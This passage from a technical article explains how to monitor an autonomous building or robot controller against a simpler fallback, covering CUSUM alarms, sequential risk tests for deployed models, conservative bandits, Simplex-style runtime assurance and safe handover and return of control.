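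The alarm threshold depends on what the operator wants to detect. If the gap moves from −10 to −2, something has changed, but the autonomous controller is still performing better than the fallback. Detecting that the gap has left its normal value is therefore a different problem from establishing that it is above zero, which can take far more data. Neither result shows whether the plant is near a safety limit. If a room has to stay below 27 °C, the alarm should use the measured temperature and go off at a single reliable reading of perhaps 25 °C, because an operator can wait ten hours for evidence of wasted electricity but not of overheating.

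### Adding up small deviations

One hourly reading can't distinguish a gap of −10 from a gap of −2, because the difference is no larger than the noise. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the evidence that a reading $x$ provides for a mean of −2 over a mean of −10 is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probability densities:

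$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid -2)}{p(x\mid -10)} = \frac{(x+10)^2-(x+2)^2}{2\cdot 8^2} = \frac{x+6}{8}$$

Readings above −6, the midpoint between the two means, count towards a change, and readings below −6 count against one. Leaving out the constant 8, the test keeps the running sum

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

where $\mu_0 = -10$ is the normal gap and $k = 4$ is the allowance, the amount by which a reading may exceed normal without adding to the sum. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$, here 40. The floor at zero matters because nobody knows in advance when a change will begin. Without it, 100 healthy hours would bring the sum to about −400, and a real change would have to make up all of that before anyone heard of it.

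The allowance is half the shift the operator wants to detect. According to the University of the Aegean's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this choice detects that shift fastest among all charts with the same interval between false alarms.

Suppose the average gap shifts to −2 and the next nine hourly readings are +3, −8, 0, −5, +6, −9, −1, +4 and −3. Starting from zero, the sum goes 9, 7, 13, 14, 26, 23, 28, 38, 41, so it passes 40 and triggers the alarm in the ninth hour. Each reading after the shift adds 4 on average, so reaching 40 typically takes about 10 hours.

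The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has a table of average waiting times for these settings, $k = 1/2$ and $h = 5$ in units of the standard deviation. It also covers the simpler Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when any single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. The results, converted to the chiller plant, are as follows.

| Actual gap, kWh per hour | Hours to a CUSUM alarm | Hours to a Shewhart alarm |
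|---|---|---|
| −10 (no change) | 465 | 370 |
| −6 | 38 | 155 |
| −2 | 10.4 | 44 |
| +6 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| +14 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The 465-hour figure applies to a chart that signals both rises and falls. False alarms are equally common in both directions, so an operator who watches only for rises gets a false alarm about every 930 hours, or 39 days. The intervals between false alarms vary a lot. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, half of the false alarms came within 255 readings, though the average interval was about 370.

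When the alarm sounds after a shift to −2, the autonomous controller is still saving 2 kWh an hour, and switching to the fallback would lose that saving. The sensible response is to look for the cause. The chart also gives an estimate of the new gap, which is the normal value plus the allowance plus the final sum divided by the number of readings since the sum was last at zero. In the nine-hour example this is −10 + 4 + 41/9 = −1.4. But nine readings with a standard deviation of 8 leave a standard error of 2.7, so the true gap could easily be above zero. Showing with reasonable confidence that a gap of −2 is negative would take about 64 readings, which bring the standard error down to 1.

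An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives older readings progressively less weight, does about as well. The chapter's version detects the same shift in 10.36 readings, with the same false-alarm interval. The chapter also describes a head start for charts restarted after a repair, in which the sum begins at half the alarm level instead of zero. If the repair did not work, the head start cuts the average detection time from 10.4 to 6.35 readings, while shortening the false-alarm interval only from 465 to 430. It seems a good default for the days after someone has retrained the controller or recalibrated its sensors.

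### Correlated readings

The calculation so far assumes that each hour's reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true of a building. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, explain that successive readings become correlated when they are taken faster than the process can absorb a disturbance. A building takes hours to absorb one. Errors in the plant model also persist, because the weather that causes them persists.

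Suppose a humid spell makes the model underestimate the fallback by 8 kWh in each of eleven consecutive hours. The estimated gap is then about −2 each hour, each reading adds 4, and the sum reaches 44. The test has counted a single event as eleven separate pieces of evidence. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) shows that, for a test closely related to the CUSUM, stronger positive correlation shortens the interval between false alarms. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum is three times what a calculation assuming independence gives. The 930 hours in the example would then be far too optimistic.

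A common remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors, which should be independent. But as Larsen and colleagues point out, the predictions adapt to the change. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of +8 produces an average error of +8 in the first hour but only +4 after that. The noise also shrinks, from 8 to about 6.9, but the lasting shift still falls from 1 standard deviation to 0.58. With the same settings, detection takes nearly 30 hours rather than 10.

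Daily averages are an alternative. At that correlation, the average of 24 readings has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a shift of +8 is nearly three standard deviations. According to the table, the alarm would detect this shift in under three days, and false alarms would be more than a year apart. This is a good choice if three days of a slightly worse controller are tolerable, though weather patterns that last a week would also invalidate this calculation.

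Choosing the alarm level by simulation is safer than taking it from published tables. Larsen and colleagues simulate a correlated process and adjust the level until the average time between false alarms reaches the target. An operator could do much the same by replaying records of the plant's healthy operation through the test, in blocks of several days to preserve the correlation.

### Adjusting for the weather

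A heatwave that shrinks the healthy gap from −10 to −6, a shift of half a standard deviation, would set off a CUSUM alarm after 38 hours on average, based on the table above. Long heatwaves would therefore cause false alarms.

To prevent this, the operator can fit the normal gap as a function of outdoor temperature, humidity and time of the week over a healthy reference period, then chart the difference between each reading and the fitted value. In the heatwave, the expected gap is −6 and the reading is about −6, so the difference stays near zero. If the noise also grows in hot weather, dividing the difference by the standard deviation for those conditions lets the operator use one alarm level all year.

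The adjustment should include only conditions that the controllers can't influence. This excludes measured cooling load, because a controller that begins to overcool could raise the load, and the adjustment would then mask the higher cost. Refitting the function every week on recent data has a similar effect, because slow drift becomes part of the baseline.

The fitted value also has to be accurate. If the true normal gap is −8 and the operator believes it is −10, the average interval between false rises drops from 930 hours to about 140. A heatwave hotter than anything in the reference period has no established normal gap, so the operator should flag those hours as outside the range of the test.

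### Tests that remain valid when checked every hour

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some operators would prefer to limit the probability of ever having one, particularly if an alarm leads to expensive retraining. Repeating an ordinary significance test every hour doesn't provide that limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this by simulating yes-or-no data in which nothing changed. A standard 10% test kept to its 10% false-alarm rate when they applied it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Splitting the 10% among the successive checks restores the guarantee but makes the test less sensitive than it could be, because the split ignores the overlap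 in data between one check and the next.

Their alternative uses confidence sequences, which are confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Their method monitors the risk of a prediction model, meaning its average loss, and tests

$$H_0: R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: R_T > R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $R_S$ is the risk under the original conditions, $R_T$ the risk in use, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ the tolerated increase. The monitor computes an upper bound on $R_S$ once, updates a lower bound on $R_T$ with each observation, and sounds the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the increase never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of any alarm, however long the monitor runs, is at most a chosen $\delta$.

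The tolerance separates harmful shifts from benign ones. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Moving the digits within the frame was the only consistently harmful distortion, although it probably looks the mildest to a human. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could have raised an alarm for all of the distortions.

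If the gap replaces the loss, $R_S$ is −10. A tolerance of zero tests whether the gap has risen at all, while a tolerance of 10 tests whether the autonomous controller has become worse than the fallback. A drift from −10 to −4 would count as benign with a tolerance of 10.

The method assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but it needs bounded losses and independent observations. Losses are easy to bound for a plant of limited capacity, but a wide range makes the estimate less precise. If the gap can lie anywhere from −50 to +50, the classical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) places the average of 240 readings only to within about 8 kWh at 95% confidence, even for a single check. Podkopaev and Ramdas got much tighter results from bounds that adapt to the observed variance, which would help here because the readings mostly stay near −10. As before, the readings are not independent, and daily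 averages only partly fix this.

When conditions keep changing, the method tests the running risk, which is an average over everything since monitoring began. This makes it slow to detect a widening gap after a long healthy period. If the gap is −10 for 240 hours and then jumps to +20, the running average doesn't reach zero for another 120 hours. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a known fix, which is to start a new test at every time step and sound the alarm when any of them rejects. Tests that start after the jump don't include the healthy period in their averages. The guarantee then changes to an average of at least $1/\delta$ observations between false alarms, so with hourly observations, $\delta = 0.001$ gives an average of at least 1,000 hours.

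### When the true cost of the fallback is missing

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test requires the correct answer, or label, for at least some predictions. For a gap monitor, the equivalent is the fallback's true cost, which nobody observes in ordinary operation. If a monitor applies the test to shadow estimates instead, the guarantee covers only the estimated gap, which still includes the plant model's bias.

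Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off between high and low errors, then track, without labels, how often the estimates exceed it. The second model only has to rank cases roughly. In their tests on four datasets, it explained just 10–26% of the variance in the errors. Tracking how often the estimates exceeded the cut-off still detected 83% of harmful shifts, with 11% of alarms false. Tracking the average estimated error detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data with natural differences between states and years, the better method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although less than 2% of its alarms were false.

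The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases the second model wrongly flags as high-error are no more common in use than in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but in a chiller plant, ordinary fouling violates it badly. Fouling raises the estimated gap by 8 kWh in every hour while the true gap stays at −10 kWh, so the monitor wrongly flags many more hours. A method without labels can't detect this because all its information about the fallback comes from the outdated model.

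Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many predicted ones. At each step, they estimate the risk as

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde\ell_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is a loss calculated with a predicted label and $\ell$ is one calculated with a true label. The first sum covers $N$ unlabelled cases. The second covers $n$ labelled cases and corrects the first for errors in the predictions. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on predictions, and the monitor learns it from past data. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but never biases it. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as that of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

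In an image-recognition test with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases per step, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only labels did so at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the combined and label-only methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. Using predictions therefore shortened the delay by only about 40 steps in the first test and 30 in the second. The tests also had a fairly generous allowance for false alarms, normally a 25% chance of ever raising one.

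### A few hours of real fallback operation as labels

None of these three studies compares two controllers. Still, their results suggest a use for short periods in which the fallback really runs the plant: the metered hours could play the part of labels, and the shadow estimates that of predictions. This is an inference and not a tested method. With $\eta = 1$, the corrected estimate of the fallback's cost would be

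$$\hat C_F = \text{average shadow estimate} + \text{average of (metered} - \text{estimated) over the fallback hours}$$

In the fouled plant, the correction is +8 and the corrected gap is 98 − 108 = −10. With worn cooling-tower fans, the correction is +1 and the corrected gap is 102 − 101 = +1. Both corrected gaps match the true gaps.

The analogy is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues' method needs labelled cases at every step, drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. The operator would have to choose the fallback's hours at random, including hot afternoons, when handing over control is least convenient. Running it for a few quiet hours on Sunday nights would correct the model only for Sunday nights. Consecutive hours also share weather and a building temperature, so a four-hour trial is closer to one independent label than to four. The first hours after a switch still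 reflect the previous controller, which is why Luo and colleagues discarded two of them.

If the fallback controller takes over for two randomly timed six-hour trials a week, the operator gives up about 120 of the 1,680 kWh that the autonomous controller saves in a healthy week. Discarding the first two hours of each trial leaves eight usable hours a week. If the model's average error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 6 kWh, the eight trials in four weeks give an estimate of the correction with a standard error of about 2 kWh. That is precise enough to distinguish a gap of −10 kWh from zero, but not a gap of +1 kWh from one of −2 kWh. The correction takes weeks to estimate, so it can't replace an hourly CUSUM, but the operator could use it to check whether the CUSUM is tracking the right number.

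### Why a budget of past savings hides drift

Another way to judge a controller against a trusted default is to limit its total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try out new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind the revenue of the old one. A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Wu and colleagues require that, after every round,

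$$G \ge (1-\alpha)\,G_0$$

where $G$ is the learner's total reward so far, $G_0$ is the total that the default would have brought, and $\alpha$ is the allowance. The left side minus the right side is the budget. Before trying an option, their algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be afterwards. If that is negative, it plays the default, which builds the budget up again.

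Applied to energy use, the rule would let the autonomous controller run as long as its total stays within, say, 105% of the fallback's estimated total. If the autonomous controller uses 90 kWh an hour and the fallback would use 100, each hour adds 105 − 90 = 15 kWh to the reserve, which reaches 3,600 kWh after 240 hours. If the autonomous controller then deteriorates and uses 120 kWh an hour, each hour removes 15 kWh, so the plant can use 20 kWh an hour more than the fallback would for another ten days without breaking the rule. The CUSUM above would add 26 an hour after such a jump and raise an alarm in about two hours.

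The rule guarantees, as intended, that the total loss from experimenting stays within a set fraction. It detects drift poorly because its sensitivity depends on history. After a year of savings, it would allow many months of waste, while a controller in its first hour has no reserve and could lose command because of one bad reading. Wu and colleagues also assume that each option's average reward is fixed, which is not true under drift, and, in the basic version, that the default's average is known. If a shadow estimate replaces that known average, a plant model that overestimates the fallback's hourly energy use by 6 kWh adds 6.3 kWh of false reserve every hour.

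Later versions change other parts of the rule, but none of them deals with old savings. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the default's reward vary with circumstances, as a chiller plant's cost does with the weather, but its basic version assumes that the reward is known. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards received rather than their expected values, which suits an operator who has to pay the actual bill. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes an algorithm that has to meet the constraint only at set checkpoints, and its budget did go negative between them.

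Capping the reserve would. If the reserve can never exceed 40 kWh, a cost of 120 exhausts it in three hours. The amount missing from a full reserve then follows

$$D_t = \max(0,\; D_{t-1} + C_A - 1.05\,\hat C_F)$$

which is a CUSUM again, with readings counting against the controller only when the gap exceeds 5% of the fallback's cost. Unlike the earlier chart, it ignores a move from −10 to −2 almost completely. An operator could run both, one to find out that something has changed and the other to find out that the fallback has become clearly better.

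### Persistence and the price of a false alarm

Many alarm systems have a persistence requirement, such as three readings in a row above a limit. The rule is easy to explain to plant staff and prevents a single faulty reading from triggering an alarm. But it ignores near misses, such as two high readings followed by a normal one. If the operator requires three consecutive hours with a gap above zero, independent readings produce a false alarm about every 950 hours, nearly the same as the one-sided CUSUM. Detecting a shift in the mean gap from −10 to −2 takes 24 hours on average, against 10 for the CUSUM. Correlation between readings causes more false alarms under this rule too, because after one high reading the next two are likely to be high.

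Running several such rules together speeds up detection, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that it also causes far more false alarms. A CUSUM already has some persistence built in, because a single reading would have to be above +34 to trigger it when it starts from zero.

The manual for the statistics software SAS lists three ways to choose the settings of a CUSUM: from the desired average intervals, from error probabilities, or from costs. A calculation from costs needs to know how the intervals depend on the alarm level. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed readings is

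$$\text{hours to alarm} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta = \frac{\text{shift}-k}{\sigma},\quad b = \frac{h}{\sigma} + 1.166$$

With no shift, $\Delta = -0.5$ and the exponential term dominates, so each 8 kWh added to the alarm level multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. With a shift of +8, $\Delta = +0.5$ and the same 8 kWh delays detection by only two more hours.

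Suppose a false alarm takes up staff time equivalent to 500 kWh, the gap shifts by +8 four times a year, and each hour of delay in detecting a shift wastes 8 kWh. The yearly loss is 500 kWh for each false alarm, plus 8 kWh for each hour of delay across the four shifts.

| Alarm level $h$ | Hours between false alarms | Hours to detect a +8 shift | Yearly cost, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 120 | 6 | 37,100 |
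| 40 | 930 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 56 | 7,000 | 14 | 1,080 |
| 72 | 52,000 | 18 | 670 |
| 88 | 380,000 | 22 | 730 |

The best level is around 72, much higher than the textbook value of 40. When a small loss of efficiency costs little per hour, it is worth waiting most of a day for better evidence. The exact optimum is unreliable, though, because an interval of 52,000 hours is about six years, and no plant has six years of healthy, unchanging operation to check it against. It also depends on readings being independent and on extreme errors being as rare as the normal distribution implies. Costs change little between 56 and 88, but setting the level much too low is expensive, so it makes sense to err on the high side.

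If the first response to an alarm is a five-hour trial of the fallback, a false alarm loses about 50 kWh of savings instead of 500, which lowers the best alarm level to about 56. The trial would also provide the metered hours needed to correct the plant model. But it puts the fallback in command, so the plant must first be in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its safety limits.

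## When an alarm can safely hand control to the fallback

A fallback can lose the ability to keep the plant within its limits before the plant has broken any of them. In the room that has to stay below 27 °C, suppose the fallback responds to heat by starting another chiller. The chiller takes 20 minutes to have any effect, and the room warms by 0.1 °C a minute until then. Handing over at 24 °C keeps the room within its limit, but 26 °C is too late because the room reaches 28 °C before the chiller has any effect. Recoverable states are those from which the fallback can still keep the system within its safety limits, and in this example they end at 25 °C.

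### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is designed to make the handover in time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to work by Lui Sha and colleagues in 1994, who wanted to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems. An advanced controller (here the autonomous controller) normally runs the system while a simpler baseline controller (the fallback) stands by. A decision module hands control to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable states.

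Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region $R$ as the largest set of states that contains no violation of a safety limit and that the system never leaves under the fallback:

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R$$

Here $\beta(s)$ is the fallback's command in state $s$, and $f$ is the plant's response. The room at 26 °C does not yet violate a constraint, but it is outside $R$ because the fallback's commands would lead to a violation.

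The decision module has to look one step ahead. If the autonomous controller proposes command $a$ and $f(s,a)$ lies outside $R$, the fallback acts instead. For a predictable plant, a one-step simulation is enough. For an uncertain one, the module can compute every state the plant might reach within the step. It can also skip the prediction and check the current state against a smaller region, made by shrinking $R$ inward by the furthest the state can move in one step. This takes little computation but causes some unnecessary handovers.

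### A better controller that takes over too late

Phan and colleagues illustrate the region with a fallback that does nothing but brake. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

For example, a warehouse cart that travels at 4 m/s and can slow down by 2 m/s every second needs 4 m to stop. Its autonomous controller has failed to recognise an obstacle and would drive the cart into it at full speed.

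| Distance left at handover | Result under the fallback |
|---|---|
| 5 m | Stops 1 m short |
| 3 m | Hits the obstacle at 2 m/s |
| 1 m | Hits the obstacle at 3.5 m/s |

The fallback is the better controller in every row but prevents the collision only in the first row. The cart covers the last metre before the 4 m boundary in a quarter of a second.

The switch has to happen while more than 4 m remains. If the decision module checks every 0.1 s, the autonomous controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² just after a check. By the next check, the cart has travelled 0.41 m and reached 4.2 m/s, and it needs another 4.41 m to stop. The module therefore has to hand control to the fallback at any check that finds less than 4.82 m ahead. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, includes this sampling interval in its machine-checked proofs for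 drones. While working on the proof for one drone following another, they discovered that safety also required an upper limit on the interval.

### What the variants prove

The original design requires engineers to verify the fallback before the system runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers can compute a suitable fallback and switching rule directly when the plant and its limits are linear, but have no direct method when they are not.

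Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) automate the verification in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. Their software takes models of the plant and the fallback and follows every possible trajectory from a set of starting states until no new states appear. If none of these states violates the specification, they form a proven recoverable region, which determines the switching logic. The specification can include deadlines as well as limits. For example, in a simulation of two water tanks, a tank that ran low had to be refilled within 30 time units.

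The calculation has to overestimate where the plant can go, so the proven region is usually smaller than the true safe region. To avoid needless handovers, the software tries to enlarge the proven region during operation. When a command from the autonomous controller would take the plant outside the region, the software tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the new state. If it can't, it can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region and add that sequence to the fallback. On simulated Formula 1 tracks, the basic switching check took about 10 milliseconds and extending the region took less than a second. Repairing the fallback over ten laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

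Black-Box Simplex does not need a verified fallback. At each step, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands, starting with the autonomous controller's proposed command. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it keeps the system safe indefinitely, for instance by ending with a car parked at the roadside. Otherwise, the module continues with the last sequence it accepted. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only safe ones.

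They tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft with neural networks for collision avoidance. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen, against a required 1,500. It is less clear whether the check could keep up in flight. A laptop simulated one aircraft at 55 times real speed, so simulating fifteen in turn would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions. If a check runs out of time, the stored sequence keeps the aircraft safe, but the autonomous controller loses command.

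Neural Simplex keeps the verified fallback and adds retraining. While the fallback is in control, the neural controller keeps proposing commands that are not carried out. A simulation applies each one for a single step, and the training algorithm penalises those that would take the system out of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues started a simulated rover from 10,000 random positions, and 456 of the runs led to a handover. They then tested the neural controller alone on 1,000 starts. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of them before retraining and in 8 afterwards. In a simulated artificial pancreas, where the fallback simply turns off the insulin pump, a deliberately undertrained controller failed in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

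The penalties seem to matter. In a separate pendulum simulation, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers by replacing every unrecoverable command with the fallback's and learning only from the replacement. These controllers still proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained with penalties did so in none. But the safety guarantee comes from the switching, not the retraining, and the rover would still need its fallback because of the 8 remaining failures.

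All these proofs depend on a correct plant model. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this requirement overly burdensome, since conventional control theory shares it. But drift can make the model wrong, as fouling did in the chiller plant. If a heavier load reduces the cart's deceleration from 2 to 1.6 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 4 m to 5 m. A decision module still using 2 m/s² would classify a distance of 4.5 m as recoverable, and the cart would hit the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s.

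### A test on physical machines

Nesti and colleagues tested the arrangement on hardware. They ran a neural controller and a fallback on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Three of the authors have ties to the company that makes it. One of the machines was an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They approximated its recoverable region by an ellipsoid and computed an instability index,

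$$x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

where $x$ contains the angles and speeds and the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 at equilibrium and 1 at the boundary, where the fallback takes over. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback took command and steadied it.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but not proof that it always will. The monitor used the current state instead of the predicted next one, although Nesti and colleagues say that a stability guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was conservative, and this caused no failures in their tests. A complete exchange with the neural controller took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle, so the monitor also switches to the fallback when no new command arrives.

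The second machine was a rover in a corridor. Its fallback limits the speed near obstacles and commands a stop when one is very close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback commanded a stop within the 100-millisecond sensor cycle.

### Why a gap alarm can't replace the boundary check

The gap alarm can't trigger every handover, so some systems need a recoverable region even though it is hard to compute. The cart has only a fraction of a second to hand over control, whereas the statistical alarms described earlier need hours of readings. The alarm can also miss rare hazards because they barely change the average. If a controller causes an accident once in 10,000 hours and the damage is equivalent to 5,000 kWh, the average gap rises by only 0.5 kWh an hour, from −10 to −9.5, which is far below the shift of 8 that the chiller plant's CUSUM is tuned to detect.

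If the monitor assigned an enormous cost to a collision, it could skip the averaging. With the obstacle 5 m away, the predicted cost would be far higher under the autonomous controller than under the fallback, so one reading would be enough. At 3 m, both controllers hit the obstacle, and if any collision carries the same cost, the difference disappears. The alarm would therefore have to act on the last reading before the fallback loses its ability to stop, which makes it a boundary check with the added difficulty of predicting what the autonomous controller will do next.

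In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) describe a wrapper that switches controllers based on estimated performance. It uses a critic, a learned estimate of the reward still to come under the autonomous controller. The autonomous controller acts when this estimate has risen by a set amount above the last accepted value. Otherwise the fallback acts, apart from random exceptions that become rarer over time. They prove that if the fallback reaches a goal and stays there with at least a given probability, the combination does too. In four simulated tasks, the wrapper achieved the highest possible rate of reaching the goal.

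The guarantee works because the autonomous controller gets a limited number of turns. If the critic starts at −100, cannot exceed 0, and has to rise by 1 each time, it can justify at most 100 turns. The random exceptions also eventually stop, and the fallback then keeps control permanently. This suits a robot that has to reach a destination, but a chiller plant that never stops would eventually lose its savings. The proof also assumes that the fallback can succeed from every state, which is not true of the cart at 3 m. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not prevent violations of safety constraints.

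The boundary check has the opposite weakness, because it can't detect a safe controller that performs badly. Before retraining, Phan and colleagues' rover ran out of time in 35 of its 1,000 test runs without reaching the target or proposing an unrecoverable command. After about 50,000 training updates, runs with an unrecoverable command had fallen from 100 to 43, but these timeouts had risen to 50. Mehmood and colleagues prove a version of this behavior, which they consider desirable and call transparency. If the autonomous controller's commands are always recoverable and the other components work optimally, the autonomous controller stays in command at every step. A chiller controller that wastes 4 kWh an hour at a comfortable 22 °C would therefore stay in charge indefinitely.

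Running both makes sense, with the boundary check acting in every control cycle and overriding the slower gap alarm. The boundary check also makes a planned handover safer because, as long as its model is right, the plant is always recoverable when the gap alarm goes off.

The gap monitor can in turn help keep that model accurate. If the loaded cart takes longer than predicted to slow down in ordinary driving, the prediction error rises, and the operator can widen the safety margin before an emergency. This is an inference from how the two methods work, not a result of the experiments above. Worn brakes do not show up in the data if the autonomous controller never brakes hard, just like the faulty chiller that only the fallback would start. The cart would therefore also need an occasional braking test.

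### Starting the fallback without a jolt

A fallback that has been running in shadow may be in no condition to take over. Many classical feedback loops keep a running sum of past errors, which corrects persistent deviations. Suppose the fallback sets a cooling valve to

$$u = 10e + I$$

per cent open, where $e$ is the room's temperature above target and the sum $I$ grows by $2e$ each minute. The autonomous controller keeps the room at 23 °C with the valve 40% open, but the fallback's target is 22 °C. The error stays at 1 °C because the fallback's commands never reach the valve. In half an hour, $I$ climbs from 30 to 90, and a handover would throw the valve from 40% to fully open.

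The usual remedy, bumpless transfer, resets the sum every cycle so that the fallback's output matches the current command. Here $I = 40 - 10 = 30$, so the fallback starts at 40% and adjusts from there. But a fallback that is reset every cycle no longer computes what it would have done by itself, and the gap estimate requires that. The monitor therefore needs two copies of the fallback, one that follows its own simulated trajectory and one that stays ready for handover.

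The reset also has to keep the safety proof valid. Maderbacher and colleagues define their recoverable region over the plant's state and the fallback's internal state together, and their algorithm updates both in every cycle, whichever controller is in control. A room at 24.9 °C might be recoverable if the fallback starts with the valve nearly fully open, but not if it starts with the valve at 40%.

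In an emergency, stopping quickly has to take priority over stopping smoothly. If the cart's fallback built up its braking evenly over half a second to avoid a jolt, the stopping distance would grow from 4 m to about 5 m.

### Returning control

If control returns to the autonomous controller as soon as the fallback has restored a safe state, the fallback may have to take over again moments later. In Maderbacher and colleagues' water tank example, control switched rapidly back and forth once the tanks were nearly full, because the autonomous controller kept adding water. Designers avoid this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for handing it to the fallback.

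| System | Fallback takes over when | Autonomous controller returns when |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex, as Phan and colleagues describe it | The next command is unrecoverable | Someone re-enables it |
| Rover of Phan and colleagues, at full speed | An obstacle would be closer than 0.41 m | The nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away |
| Artificial pancreas of Phan and colleagues | The next dose is unrecoverable | A simulation predicts no handover within a time of 10 |
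| Black-Box Simplex of Mehmood and colleagues | The proposed sequence fails the check | A later sequence passes |
| Pendulum of Nesti and colleagues | The instability index reaches 1 | It falls below 0.1 |
| Rover of Nesti and colleagues, after a stop | An obstacle is in the closest zone | An operator acknowledges the stop |

The extra 0.4 m for Phan and colleagues' rover is the distance it can cover in five control steps, so another handover can't follow immediately. They found that the exact margin made little difference to the system's behaviour. Slagel and colleagues prove a general rule for safe return, which requires the original switching condition to hold again whenever the autonomous controller regains control. They also give a rule for showing that the fallback can restore that condition, but it proves this only for at least one run of the system, not every run.

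A minimum time between switches is another safeguard, because two controllers that are each stable can be unstable in alternation. Suppose that, after a switch, a deviation from the target can briefly double before it dies away, with the bound

$$|x(t)| \le 2e^{-t/10}\,|x(0)|$$

for $t$ in minutes. Switching every 5 minutes could then multiply the deviation by $2e^{-0.5} \approx 1.2$ each time. Waiting longer than $10 \ln 2 \approx 7$ minutes guarantees that it shrinks. The waiting time should apply to returns and to handovers that only save energy. It should never delay a handover at the safety boundary.

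After a gap alarm, being well inside the boundary is not enough to justify returning control, because the chiller plant may have been at a safe 22 °C the whole time. Someone first has to find out why the gap widened and retrain the controller or repair the equipment. While the fallback is in control, the autonomous controller's energy use has to be estimated, so the operator could require an estimated gap of −5 kWh an hour rather than just below zero, then return control for a few trial days to confirm the savings with metered data.

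## Experiments in simulation and emulation

In a simulation, each controller can run on its own copy of the system under the same conditions, so the experimenter can measure how well both perform instead of estimating one. An emulator allows much the same comparison with real software sending data over an artificial network link in real time. Most experiments of this kind come from computer networking. They measure the performance gap between the controllers well, but the alarms they test during operation mostly rely on other signals.

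### Warning signs that leave out the fallback

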